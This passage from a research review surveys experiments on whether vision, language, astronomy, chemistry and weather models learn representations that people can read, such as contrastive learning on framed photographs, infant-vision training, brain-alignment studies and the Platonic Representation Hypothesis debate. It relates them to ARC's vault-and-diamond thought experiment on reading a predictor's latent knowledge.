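If the surface variables also show a tenfold reduction, the human advantage is 1. A value well above 1 would be evidence for the argument.

Each of the following experiments meets part of this standard. Most use still photographs, and they mainly measure categories and judgments that people supplied, so the second half of the ratio remains unknown.

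### One object in the middle of the picture

The first detailed work on framing concerned contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The method makes two altered copies of each photograph, usually by cropping them differently and changing the colours. It then trains the network to produce similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for copies of different photographs.

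Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, argued that this method benefits from the way people take photographs. If a picture shows one object in the centre, both cut-outs usually contain part of it, so the network learns that a partly hidden object is still the same object. In a picture of a living room, one cut-out might show the couch and the other the refrigerator, and the network would then learn to ignore the difference between them.

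Purushwalkam and Gupta trained one network on 118,000 whole photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and another on 118,000 rectangles cut from COCO photographs around objects that annotators had marked. They trained a third on a similarly sized sample of ImageNet, in which most pictures show a single central object. They then tested how well a simple classifier could name objects from each network's internal activity. The scores are out of 100.

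| Training pictures | Test on whole photographs | Test on single objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, whole photographs | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| COCO, cut to single objects | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet sample | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The first two rows come close to the clean test for framing, since the photographs come from one collection and only the cropping differs. Cropping the training photographs around objects made object categories easier to read when the test picture also showed one object, but harder to read in whole scenes. The crops also contain fewer pixels and less variety, which may explain the lower score on whole photographs.

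The gain on single objects might have come only from testing the network on pictures like those it had trained on. To check, Purushwalkam and Gupta tested the networks on whole photographs that contained a table or a chair but not both. The network trained on rectangles still led, 74.9 to 73.6, but by much less than on single objects.

Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues disputed the explanation in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021). They found that the usual settings rarely produce two cut-outs with no overlap, so the couch and the refrigerator seldom end up as a pair. When they made the cut-outs overlap less, the network remained about as useful for later tasks.

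They also trained one method on 118,000 pictures from each of three collections. ImageNet averaged 1.7 objects per picture, COCO 7.3 and OpenImages 8.4. A linear classifier recognised pets with 68.9% accuracy using the ImageNet network, 62.6% using the COCO network and 59.3% using the OpenImages network. For recognising scenes, the ImageNet network came last at 50.0%, compared with 53.6% for COCO and 52.3% for OpenImages. Most of these differences disappeared after fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network to the new task. In object detection, the three networks then scored 53.0, 53.0 and 53.1.

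Van Gansbeke and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning does not suffer from training on crowded scenes. For eliciting latent knowledge, though, the results before fine-tuning matter more, because the reporter has to read the predictor's internal state as it is. The two papers largely agree on those results. Training pictures affect which human categories are easy to read, and the easy ones tend to be those that suit the pictures. When Assran and colleagues filtered internet video by its likeness to human activity, the gains followed the same pattern.

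*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* makes the point generally, describing the features of such networks as "intrinsically diet-dependent". For example, a network trained only on faces will learn to distinguish faces.

The benefit of a central object depends on a training method that compares cut-outs. ARC's predictor forecasts frames instead, so centering the diamond would not help it in this way. But the parts of an object usually move together, so motion in video is another clue to which parts belong to the same object.

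Purushwalkam and Gupta tried to use this clue. They trained a network on 118,000 separate video frames, and a classifier using its output reached 30.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They then tracked regions from frame to frame and trained a network to produce similar outputs for the same region at different times. Accuracy rose to 36.5%, and a score for how consistently parts of the network respond to one object from different viewpoints rose from 81.6 to 85.0. When they matched whole frames without tracking regions, accuracy was 29.3%, slightly lower than with separate frames.

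Movement can therefore provide some of what a photographer's framing provides. This favours the view that the structure of the world matters more than the photographer. However, the experiment does not fully separate the two, because the videos came from an object-tracking collection, for which people had already chosen footage with something to follow.

### What the camera's path reveals

Framing can influence a predictor only if the camera's aim depends on what is happening in the scene. Xue, Grauman and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing without Pixels*, measured this dependence using only the camera's path (its position and direction over time). They trained a small network of 300,000 parameters to match each path with a written description of the video. In the test, the network chose among five descriptions, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

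For videos in which someone films other people or a scene, the network chose correctly 36.2% of the time with one set of reconstructed paths and 46.3% with another. The path predicted whether the video showed walking with over 80% accuracy, but was almost useless for telling day from night.

When the camera was worn on the head, its path alone gave 44.8% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for a specialised network that watched the video. The path was most useful for physical activities such as basketball and bouldering. The network did better on cooking and bicycle repair, where the head moves less.

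The head-camera results are weaker evidence about framing, because the camera's path records the wearer's own movements as well as what she chose to look at. The results for people filming others are more relevant, but the ten-point gap between the two sets of paths is a reason for some caution. Software had to reconstruct the paths from the videos, and its errors may vary with what is in the scene.

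Even so, the experiment is good evidence for the first premise of the argument from human-made cameras. It also suggests how framing could matter to a predictor trained without labels. To forecast the next frame of hand-held video, a predictor has to forecast where the camera will turn, which depends on what the person holding it finds interesting. A variable for what a person is likely to pay attention to would improve the forecast. Xue and colleagues trained their network with written descriptions, so they did not test whether a predictor would learn such a variable from the frames alone.

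A fixed camera like the vault's has no movements to learn from. Xue and colleagues excluded the fixed cameras in one collection from their study for this reason.

### An infant's eyesight

One result about sensor design comes from networks trained on deliberately poor pictures. Newborns see blurred shapes with weak contrast and little colour, and their vision improves over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated this development from birth to age 25 by altering ordinary photographs during training.

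The researchers changed three properties of each picture. They blurred it by an amount that depends on the sharpness of vision at the simulated age:

blur in pixels = 4 × (20/600) × picture width ÷ (100 × acuity)

For a picture 224 pixels wide, this gives a blur of about 9 pixels for a viewer with 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for one with 20/20 vision. They also mixed the colour picture with a grey version:

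picture = (1 − S) × grey version + S × colour version

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. For contrast, they split the picture into patterns of coarse and fine stripes, removed every pattern weaker than a threshold, and put the rest back together. The threshold fell as the simulated age rose.

They then measured whether each network relied on shape or texture. The test pictures combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant. The score is

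shape bias = choices that match the shape ÷ choices that match either the shape or the texture

Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90. Networks trained in the usual way typically score between 0.2 and 0.4.

On 1.5 million photographs, a normally trained network had a shape bias of 0.34 and recognised objects with 63.0% accuracy. One version of the infant schedule raised the shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. Another version, chosen to favour shape, reached a shape bias of 0.90, which is within the human range. The effect also appeared in eight other network designs and in networks that learned without labels.

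Most of the effect came from contrast, as the researchers found when they applied the changes separately.

| Aspects of infant vision imitated | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Each figure for changed training data comes from a single trained network, but the difference between contrast and the other aspects is large. Lu and colleagues explain that the threshold removes weak patterns, which carry texture, and keeps strong ones, which mostly carry an object's overall structure.

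The standard test of shape bias can mislead, so a second test used scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape. A network trained on the infant schedule identified the shape in 36.2% of cases, and a network with ordinary training in 8.7%. A network trained on pictures with artificially altered textures identified only 14.3%, although networks trained that way score well on the standard test. The infant schedule therefore seems to have changed how the network combines parts into a whole.

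This experiment's sensor design compares well with the clean test, because the scenes, framing and network architecture stayed the same and all the networks were tested on the same sharp pictures. However, it measured shape bias, which shows which cue a network uses to name an object, rather than what a probe can read from the network.

The large effect depends partly on tuning. Lu and colleagues tried different settings, including the strength of the contrast threshold, on a smaller collection and picked three, one for its high shape bias. They then used the same settings on larger collections without further tuning, so the effect is not an accident of one data set. But because of the initial tuning, and because they describe their version of infant contrast as approximate, the effect is better evidence of what this kind of sensor can do to a network than of what infant vision does.

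The result complicates the case for human cameras. Ordinary photographs come from cameras designed to suit adult vision, yet the networks trained on them relied on texture. Matching the adult eye was not enough to produce the human preference. The researchers produced it by removing information that an adult can see.

The toy calculation suggests why that could work. If the camera blurs the diamond so much that the patches on its surface disappear, the 50 surface variables have no benefit, and the diamond's position is the better choice at any model size. A sensor that discards the right detail can therefore make a human variable the better choice even for a large predictor, but an ordinary vault camera keeps most of that detail.

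The order of the pictures also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained a network on the same range of blur, contrast and colour in random order, and it relied on shape less than the network that followed the order of human development. The network trained in developmental order came to prefer shape early and kept that preference after the pictures became sharp. If predictors behave the same way, the footage a vault predictor is first trained on might affect its concepts long after training switches to footage of the vault.

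*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applied a related method to video, which makes it somewhat closer to ARC's setting. The networks learned without labels from object-centred videos. Their training limited colour and sharpness, as Lu and colleagues' did, and also imitated how infants see scenes change smoothly over short periods. The networks coped better with damaged images and developed in some ways like biological vision. Coping better with damaged images doesn't establish that human concepts are any easier to read from the networks.

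Relying on shape wouldn't necessarily help in the vault either. A glass copy can have exactly the same shape as the diamond, but it sparkles differently, and a network that relied more on texture might detect this sooner.

### Photographs, satellite pictures and cells

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, made a much larger change to the data. They trained three copies of a 300-million-parameter network without labels. Each copy trained on 10 million pictures for the same length of time. The first learned from pictures that people take, drawn from Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, the second from satellite pictures, and the third from microscope pictures of cells.

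The researchers compared each network with human brains. Volunteers looked at photographs while scanners recorded their brain activity, and the network processed the same photographs. A linear model then tried to predict the brain activity from the network's activity:

predicted brain activity = network activity × W

where W is a table of weights fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest. This works like a linear probe, with brain activity in place of a human label. The researchers also checked whether early layers of the network matched the brain regions and moments that come first in human vision, and whether late layers matched the later ones.

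The network trained on human pictures scored highest on all three measures. The advantage extended from the first visual area of the cortex to a region in the prefrontal cortex. But training on pictures from satellites or pictures of cells also improved all three scores. Raugel and colleagues infer that very different kinds of pictures share some visual features. They suggest that these are mainly simple features, since the networks trained on satellite or cell pictures partly matched the early visual areas.

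These results give some support to both sides of the argument. With the network held fixed, training on pictures made by people led to more human-like internal activity, as the case for human-shaped data predicts. But a network can also become somewhat more like a brain by training on images of cells, which no person arranged and the naked eye cannot see.

It is hard to say which human choice produced the difference, because viewpoint, scale, subject and framing all changed together. The satellite pictures were in ordinary colour, so the match between the camera's colour channels and the eye is unlikely to explain much of their lower score. The cell pictures also differed in their colour channels and contained nothing that people had built.

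The comparison also favours the network trained on human pictures, because the volunteers saw ordinary photographs. A network trained on satellite pictures might have clear variables for roads, fields and rivers that people would recognise from above, but a photograph of a dog on a sofa would not reveal those variables. A fairer test would show the volunteers all three kinds of picture. Raugel and colleagues themselves suggest that the result may reflect what brains have learned to process.

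Researchers would have to isolate the effect of the built environment by sending the same camera along similar paths through a forest and a town, training a network on each set of footage, and testing both networks on both kinds of scene. Van Gansbeke and colleagues provide only indirect evidence. They trained one network on 90,000 pictures from driving footage, which is full of roads and cars, and fine-tuned it to label the parts of other street scenes. It scored 70.1, the same as the network trained on ImageNet. Training on street footage therefore gave no advantage even for labeling street scenes, but fine-tuning could have hidden a difference in what the networks had first learned.

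### Data, objective and design

A change in the data may matter less than a change in how the network learns. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using similarity judgments from earlier research, in which people looked at pictures of three things and picked the odd one out. To get a network's choice, the researchers found the two pictures it represented most similarly and counted the third as the odd one out. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time, and the best possible score is about 67% because people disagree with one another.

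The training data and the objective affected agreement with people, while the network's design and size made little difference. Networks with the same design and training pictures but different objectives differed substantially in how well they agreed with people. The networks that agreed most were trained on captioned pictures or a very large labelled collection. After a linear adjustment fitted to human judgments, they agreed with people 60% to 61.5% of the time, roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the best possible score.

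A linear method recovered much of how people compare objects, which is encouraging for the third premise. But much of the gain from better data may come from captions and labels, which directly show which pictures people group together. The vault's predictor receives neither, and the comparison doesn't show that the pictures alone produced the gain.

EcoSet's makers wanted its pictures to produce networks closer to human perception than those trained on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested three networks trained on EcoSet and found that they agreed with people less than ImageNet networks did. Choosing data with human vision in mind evidently doesn't always make a network more humanlike.

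Agreement also varied by concept. The networks represented food and animals well but did poorly with objects related to sport or royalty. People group a crown with a throne because of their role in human life, even though they look nothing alike. A diamond is a solid object with a characteristic look, so its place on the pedestal may be among the easier facts to read from the predictor. Ownership and theft are more like royalty because they depend on social roles, so they may be harder to read.

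The training objective seems to matter much less for predicting brain activity than it did for judgments of similarity. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) made controlled comparisons among 224 networks in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. An earlier version, *large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, reported that networks with very different designs and objectives predicted brain activity almost equally well when other factors stayed the same. The disagreement with the similarity results may come from the measures, since a linear model with many weights can fit brain activity from networks that organise their information differently.

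Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, cite this work among several studies in which data and objective often mattered more than design or size. Their own results differ. For each of 162 networks, they measured how similar its representations of 22,248 pictures of objects were to one another. They then broke each network's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions. A dimension is a group of pictures that the network treats as having something in common, each to its own degree. They measured how often each dimension reappeared in other networks.

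Volunteers looked at a sample of these dimensions and judged whether each had a recognisable meaning. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the dimensions that few networks shared, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones. The shared dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food, and networks with more of them matched human judgments better. No single factor that Mahner and colleagues examined, including the training data, accounted for the shared dimensions.

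Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reached a similar conclusion from brain scans. Networks with different designs, tasks and training data shared a set of dimensions, and these were the ones that most resembled brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on how closely it matched brain activity.

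Both results support the natural abstraction hypothesis better than the argument from human-shaped data, because the human-like part of each network does not seem to depend on the details of its training. Removing a widely shared dimension damaged the description of a network's similarities about as much as removing an unshared one. Much of what these networks represent is therefore important to how they work but hard for people to understand, even though the networks learned mostly from pictures that people took.

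In one group of 25 networks with the same design and training pictures, Mahner and colleagues also found that the training task affected how widely dimensions were shared. Dimensions were most widely shared in networks trained to recognise objects and scenes, and least in the network trained to remove noise from pictures. Forecasting pixels is a different task from removing noise, but both reward accuracy about fine detail and use no human categories. That similarity is a reason to doubt that results from networks trained on labels or captions will carry over to ARC's predictor.

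The finding that training data do not explain the shared dimensions is also limited by which datasets were compared. The networks learned from collections such as ImageNet and LAION, which differ in size and in how people gathered them, but consist largely of photographs taken with ordinary cameras, at a human scale, of things someone thought worth photographing. If those common features produce the shared dimensions, comparing these collections would not reveal it.

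## Whether larger models and different instruments lead to the same representations

Networks trained on different collections of photographs share many dimensions, but the photographs also have much in common, which could explain the overlap. The claim that the world's structure and model scale lead to shared representations needs a harder test, using models whose data come from very different sources. If the world determines which variables predict best, and larger models find those variables more reliably, these models should become more alike as they improve.

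### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are already converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and written descriptions are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover what casts them.

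Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect larger models to converge on the same representations. As the number of tasks grows, fewer representations work well for all of them. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely than a small one to be able to express it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, so extra capacity need not lead to stranger variables. Still, the variables that are simplest for a network may be unfamiliar to people.

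They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to distinguish pairs that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. When it does this as well as possible, the similarity it gives to two observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a and b occur close together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose a thief and a ringing alarm each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%. The ratio in brackets is 0.005 ÷ (0.01 × 0.01) = 50. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures and sentences occur as often as the events do, so a model of the pictures and a model of the sentences both arrive at 50.

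The one-to-one condition fails in the vault whenever a thief's flawless picture makes two situations look the same, and Huh and colleagues accept that their argument does not strictly hold when observations lose information. The probabilities are also a problem because they are frequencies in the training data. If the owner records only while the alarm is ringing, the alarm is present in every frame and the thief in half of them. The ratio becomes 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 1) = 1, and the association between thief and alarm disappears. Written descriptions of the same footage would lose it too. The two models would still converge, but on a representation that depends on when the owner chose to record.

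### Counting shared neighbours

To compare real models, Huh and colleagues asked whether two models agree about which items are most alike. They gave each photograph to a vision model and its caption to a language model, listed the k nearest items according to each, and counted the overlap:

score = average over all items of (neighbours on both lists ÷ k)

Here is an invented example with six items and k = 2.

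| Item | Two nearest photographs | Two nearest captions | Overlap ÷ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Glass copy, lamp | Glass copy, ring | 0.5 |
| Glass copy | Diamond, lamp | Diamond, ring | 0.5 |
| Ring | Diamond, glass copy | Diamond, glass copy | 1 |
| Vault door | Garage door, lamp | Garage door, diamond | 0.5 |
| Garage door | Vault door, lamp | Vault door, lamp | 1 |
| Lamp | Diamond, glass copy | Garage door, ring | 0 |

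The score is 3.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.58. Two unrelated models would score k ÷ (n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items, so the chance score here is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with vision models. They also compared 78 vision models with one another, and those that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed most. But the highest score between language and vision was only 0.16, and they left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

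They also compared distances between colours. Distances calculated from how often colours appear together in small photographs roughly matched the distances people perceive, as did distances learned from text. But human vision had already shaped the photographs, because colour cameras record three channels chosen to suit the human eye, so the photograph result may not show that a human concept can be recovered from statistics alone.

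### Larger tests in 2026

With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph may not be very near, and two models can pick the same one because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept k at 10 and added more items to choose from. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. The lower figure is still far above chance, but it means the two models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement when the set grew by the same amount.

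Koepke and colleagues explain the fall in agreement with a photograph of a car. Given millions of alternatives, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ. When the researchers instead set k to 1% of the collection, agreement stayed about the same at every collection size. They conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

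Longer captions closed only part of the gap. On ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length and levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that mostly reflects the broadest differences between pictures, it was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models. On a measure that ranks every distance between pictures, it was 51% to 58%. Agreement was poor on the kind of fine detail that distinguishes a diamond from its glass copy.

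Koepke and colleagues also checked whether recent language models continue the upward trend that Huh and colleagues had reported. They fitted a line to the original models and used it to predict the agreement of stronger ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. A negative R² means the line predicted worse than guessing the new models' average would have. The trend partly held on two measures closer to text prediction, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. These measures were the same as, or similar to, ones Huh and colleagues had used.

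Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They compared 21 language models with a vision model. Whether agreement rose with the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, depended on the captions.

| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and agreement |
|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |
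| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| DOCCI, long descriptions written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, summarised to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

With so few models, the correlation of 0.26 is indistinguishable from zero. The summarised captions did nearly as well as the full ones, so length can't be the whole explanation. Herbst and colleagues think the captions have to be clean and describe what is visible.

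The two papers disagree about the trend partly because of these captions. On the noisy Wikipedia pairs that both used, Herbst and colleagues also found a fairly weak relationship. The statistical tests differed too. Herbst and colleagues measured a correlation across old and new models together, whereas Koepke and colleagues tested whether the trend among older models predicts the newest ones. If six models had capabilities of 1 to 6 and agreement scores of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4, the correlation would be 0.93, even though agreement does not rise among the best three. So both papers' results can be right, and neither gives much reason to expect that still larger language models will reach full agreement.

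Herbst and colleagues mostly used the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, so their favourable result does not answer the objection about fine detail. Their scores between vision and language models passed 0.3 on the better captions, but pairs of models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

### How much of the agreement comes from the measure

Some similarity measures give unrelated models a score well above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that this false agreement can grow with the size of the models. Measures that compare all distances at once are prone to false agreement when each representation contains many numbers and the test contains few items. Researchers also tend to search every pair of layers for the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs, so the search is more likely to find a high score by chance.

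Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each photograph had the wrong one, and repeating the whole search many times. They took as a threshold t the score that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time, and computed

corrected score = (raw score − t) ÷ (1 − t), or 0 if the raw score is below t

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 to about 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall geometry from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Tests on video models showed the same pattern, although only the larger video models agreed more with better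 language models.

Koepke and colleagues argue that even this overstates what survives, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both critiques in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. They also prove that adding items while keeping the number of neighbours fixed makes the test compare models at shorter distances, which accounts for at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. Their analysis leaves open whether the overall geometry converges.

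*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the choice of test pictures also affects the answer. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between vision and language models was up to twice as high on photographs selected because several vision models represented them alike as on photographs those models represented differently. An average score is therefore weak evidence about any particular scene, and a vault during an elaborate theft may well be a scene that models represent differently.

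### Photographs and captions have the same makers

All of these tests have a more basic problem for the argument about human-made cameras, which is that people produce both the photographs and the captions. In the notation used earlier, a photograph is x = g(s, a), where s is the scene and a is the photographer's aim. A caption depends on x and on the person who describes it. The aim's effects on the photograph therefore carry over into the caption, and the writer adds further human selection by choosing what to mention.

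Agreement between a vision model and a language model could come from the scene or from people's choices about how to photograph and describe it, and no overlap score can measure how much each contributes. If both models group dogs together, the reason may be that dogs form a natural group any learner would find, or that people photograph dogs one at a time in the middle of the frame and then write "dog" underneath. The agreement that survives in the largest tests concerns broad categories, which we would expect under either explanation. The stronger trend on careful human descriptions doesn't settle the question either, because a careful description contains more information about the scene and more of the writer's categories.

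Huh and colleagues also mention that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, so the systems could converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

One way to reduce the confound is to replace the caption with a reading from a second instrument, pointed at something people did not make.

### Galaxies

Astronomers have many readings of this kind, because different telescopes have observed the same galaxies. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave eleven families of models images of such galaxies from two ground-based surveys and from the James Webb Space Telescope, which records infrared light. They also used spectra, which give the strength of a galaxy's light at each wavelength. They then trained linear probes to read three quantities from the models' internal activity: a galaxy's redshift (how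 far its light has shifted toward longer wavelengths, a guide to distance), its mass in stars, and its rate of star formation relative to that mass.

Larger models generally encoded these quantities better. Models that encoded them better also agreed more about which galaxies are neighbours, even when comparing image models with a spectrum model, neither of which had been trained on the other's type of data. The overall geometry mostly showed no such trend, as in the work by Gröger and colleagues. The relationship between how well models encoded these quantities and how much they agreed was also about 14 times steeper for Webb images than for spectra.

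This is better evidence for a shared world than agreement between photographs and captions, since nobody arranged the galaxies or described them in words. But nearly all the image models had learned from human-shaped data, in the form of everyday pictures or text. Borrell and colleagues also turned the telescope images, though not the spectra, into three-colour pictures that looked more like photographs. They assigned red, green and blue to selected bands of wavelengths and adjusted the brightness to keep faint structure visible. One model that had learned almost entirely from galaxy images fell within the same range as the others.

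Other human choices remain. Astronomers decide where to point a telescope, which wavelengths to record, how bright an object must be to enter a catalogue, and where one object ends and the next begins. They usually cut out a small picture with a single galaxy in the middle, much as amateur photographers center their subjects.

Larger models did not always have more similar representations, because a human decision about what a network should imitate can outweigh the effect of size. In the DINOv3 family, the smaller models had learned to imitate a large "teacher", and the bigger students were more like the teacher and less like models from other families. Only 9 of 27 comparisons within this family went in the direction the hypothesis predicts, compared with 51 of 69 outside it.

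Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, measured neighbour agreement and also tested whether a probe trained on one telescope's images would work on another's. They made 139 comparisons between surveys using 36 models, and all of them showed more neighbour agreement than chance somewhere in the network. For 31 models, they then trained a probe to read redshift from the final layer and applied it, unchanged, to images of the same galaxies from the other telescope. The average R² was 0.503 within one survey, but every R² across surveys was negative, with a median of −1.43.

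Two representations can give each galaxy the same neighbours even though a probe that works on one fails on the other. Suppose three galaxies are at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) in the representation of one telescope's images, where the first number is the redshift, and at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) in the representation of another's. A probe that reads the first number gives zero for all three galaxies in the second representation. A new probe could easily recover the redshifts, given labels for the second telescope. Similarly, an owner who trained a reporter on one vault camera might have to retrain it for another, even if both versions of the predictor grouped scenes in the same way.

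Duraphe and colleagues found no tendency for larger models to agree more after adjusting for representation width and model family. This seems to conflict with the results of Borrell and colleagues, but the two groups summarised agreement differently. Duraphe and colleagues took the highest agreement anywhere in a network, while Borrell and colleagues used one recommended layer.

It is harder to establish what the models agree on. Borrell and colleagues removed the directions their probes used from 21 pairs of models, and agreement fell in every pair. Duraphe and colleagues subtracted the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, and most of the neighbour agreement survived. So the quantities astronomers name seem to explain some of the agreement but leave much of it unexplained. The rest could be shape or orientation, which people also have words for, or a combination that nobody has named.

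The models also still hold different information. Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, merged the representations of 22 models, and the merged representation beat each individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' physical properties and shapes. If the models had fully converged, combining them would have helped little.

### Molecules and the weather

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules and materials, in which photographers play no part. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, others take the positions of its atoms in space, and others handle proteins. The representations in string-based and position-based models were more alike than Huh and colleagues had found for language and vision models. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more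 accurate ones had representations closer to those of the best-performing model.

This supports the view that the structure of the world leads good models to similar representations. But when Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a family tree by similarity, a model's place depended more on its training data than on its design. Two versions of one design, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, were far apart in the tree.

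The models also start from human science. Their inputs are atoms, or strings that chemists invented to describe how atoms connect. Much of the training data comes from simulations, so physicists' approximations determine which answers count as correct, and many designs build in the rule that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy. Because the models are given atoms, we can't tell whether they would have discovered atoms themselves. In the vault thought experiment, the predictor has to find its own way to divide up the scene.

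On structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models' representations collapsed into similar ones that carried little information. So if several predictors represented an unfamiliar theft in the same way, the owner could not infer that their representations captured what had happened.

Weather models come closer to ARC's predictor because they forecast measurements from earlier measurements, but many learn from data already expressed in quantities that people chose. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physics model fills in a regular grid with quantities such as temperature and wind. The trained model predicts hundreds of these variables for the next ten days. Since scientists chose the variables, finding a representation of temperature inside the model would not be surprising.

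GraphDOP, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, works without that step. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) explains that it learns directly from observations, including satellite measurements of radiation. One part of the network combines scattered observations into an internal description of the atmosphere, and another part uses this description to predict the readings that instruments would give at a chosen time and place. The internal description has the same role as the physical simulation in traditional forecasting, but its variables are learned in training.

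That would make GraphDOP an excellent test if all its data came from satellites, but it also learns from and must predict conventional measurements, such as those from weather stations. Training therefore directly rewards it for carrying information about quantities people had already named. Engineers also chose the satellites' wavelengths with such quantities in mind, which further encourages the model to represent them. A cleaner experiment would train a second version on satellite radiation alone and compare how many labelled examples a probe needs to find temperature and wind in each version.

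### Agreement with people

Even if all these models converged, they might converge on variables that people don't use. In the calculation with the diamond, every predictor with enough capacity used the 50 surface variables instead of the diamond's position. The representations of any two such predictors would match perfectly, but people would still have to translate both. Testing whether models represent the world as people do therefore requires comparing models with people.

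Some of that evidence points away from convergence. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the parts of a picture that people find useful for recognising an object with the parts to which a network is most sensitive. Among the most accurate of the 84 ImageNet-trained networks they tested, higher accuracy went with a poorer match to people. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, found a similar decline in how well networks predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains that respond to objects.

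These results favour the fourth premise of the case for structure and scale, that larger models will use variables people could not work with. The networks had learned from pictures that people took and labelled, so human-shaped data did not prevent the drift. But the task was to name objects, and a classifier can use any cue that goes along with the label, including the background. A predictor has to account for both the object and the background. Fel and colleagues also showed that the drift is avoidable. Training networks to attend to the same parts of pictures as people improved both their match with people and their accuracy.

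Muttenthaler and colleagues found that model size made little difference to how closely models' odd-one-out choices matched people's, while Raugel and colleagues reported that the largest networks in the family they studied, trained on pictures taken by people, resembled the brain most. The effect of size on human likeness seems to depend on the training task and on whether researchers compare attention, similarity judgments or brain activity.

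In 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind researchers returned to the odd-one-out task in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They argue that people organise concepts in levels, from fine distinctions between dog breeds to broad ones between living and non-living things, and that vision models capture some levels better than others. The team adjusted one model to imitate a set of human judgments, used that model to generate a much larger set of simulated judgments, and trained other vision models on those. The retrained models matched people better at several levels and also performed better on unfamiliar pictures.

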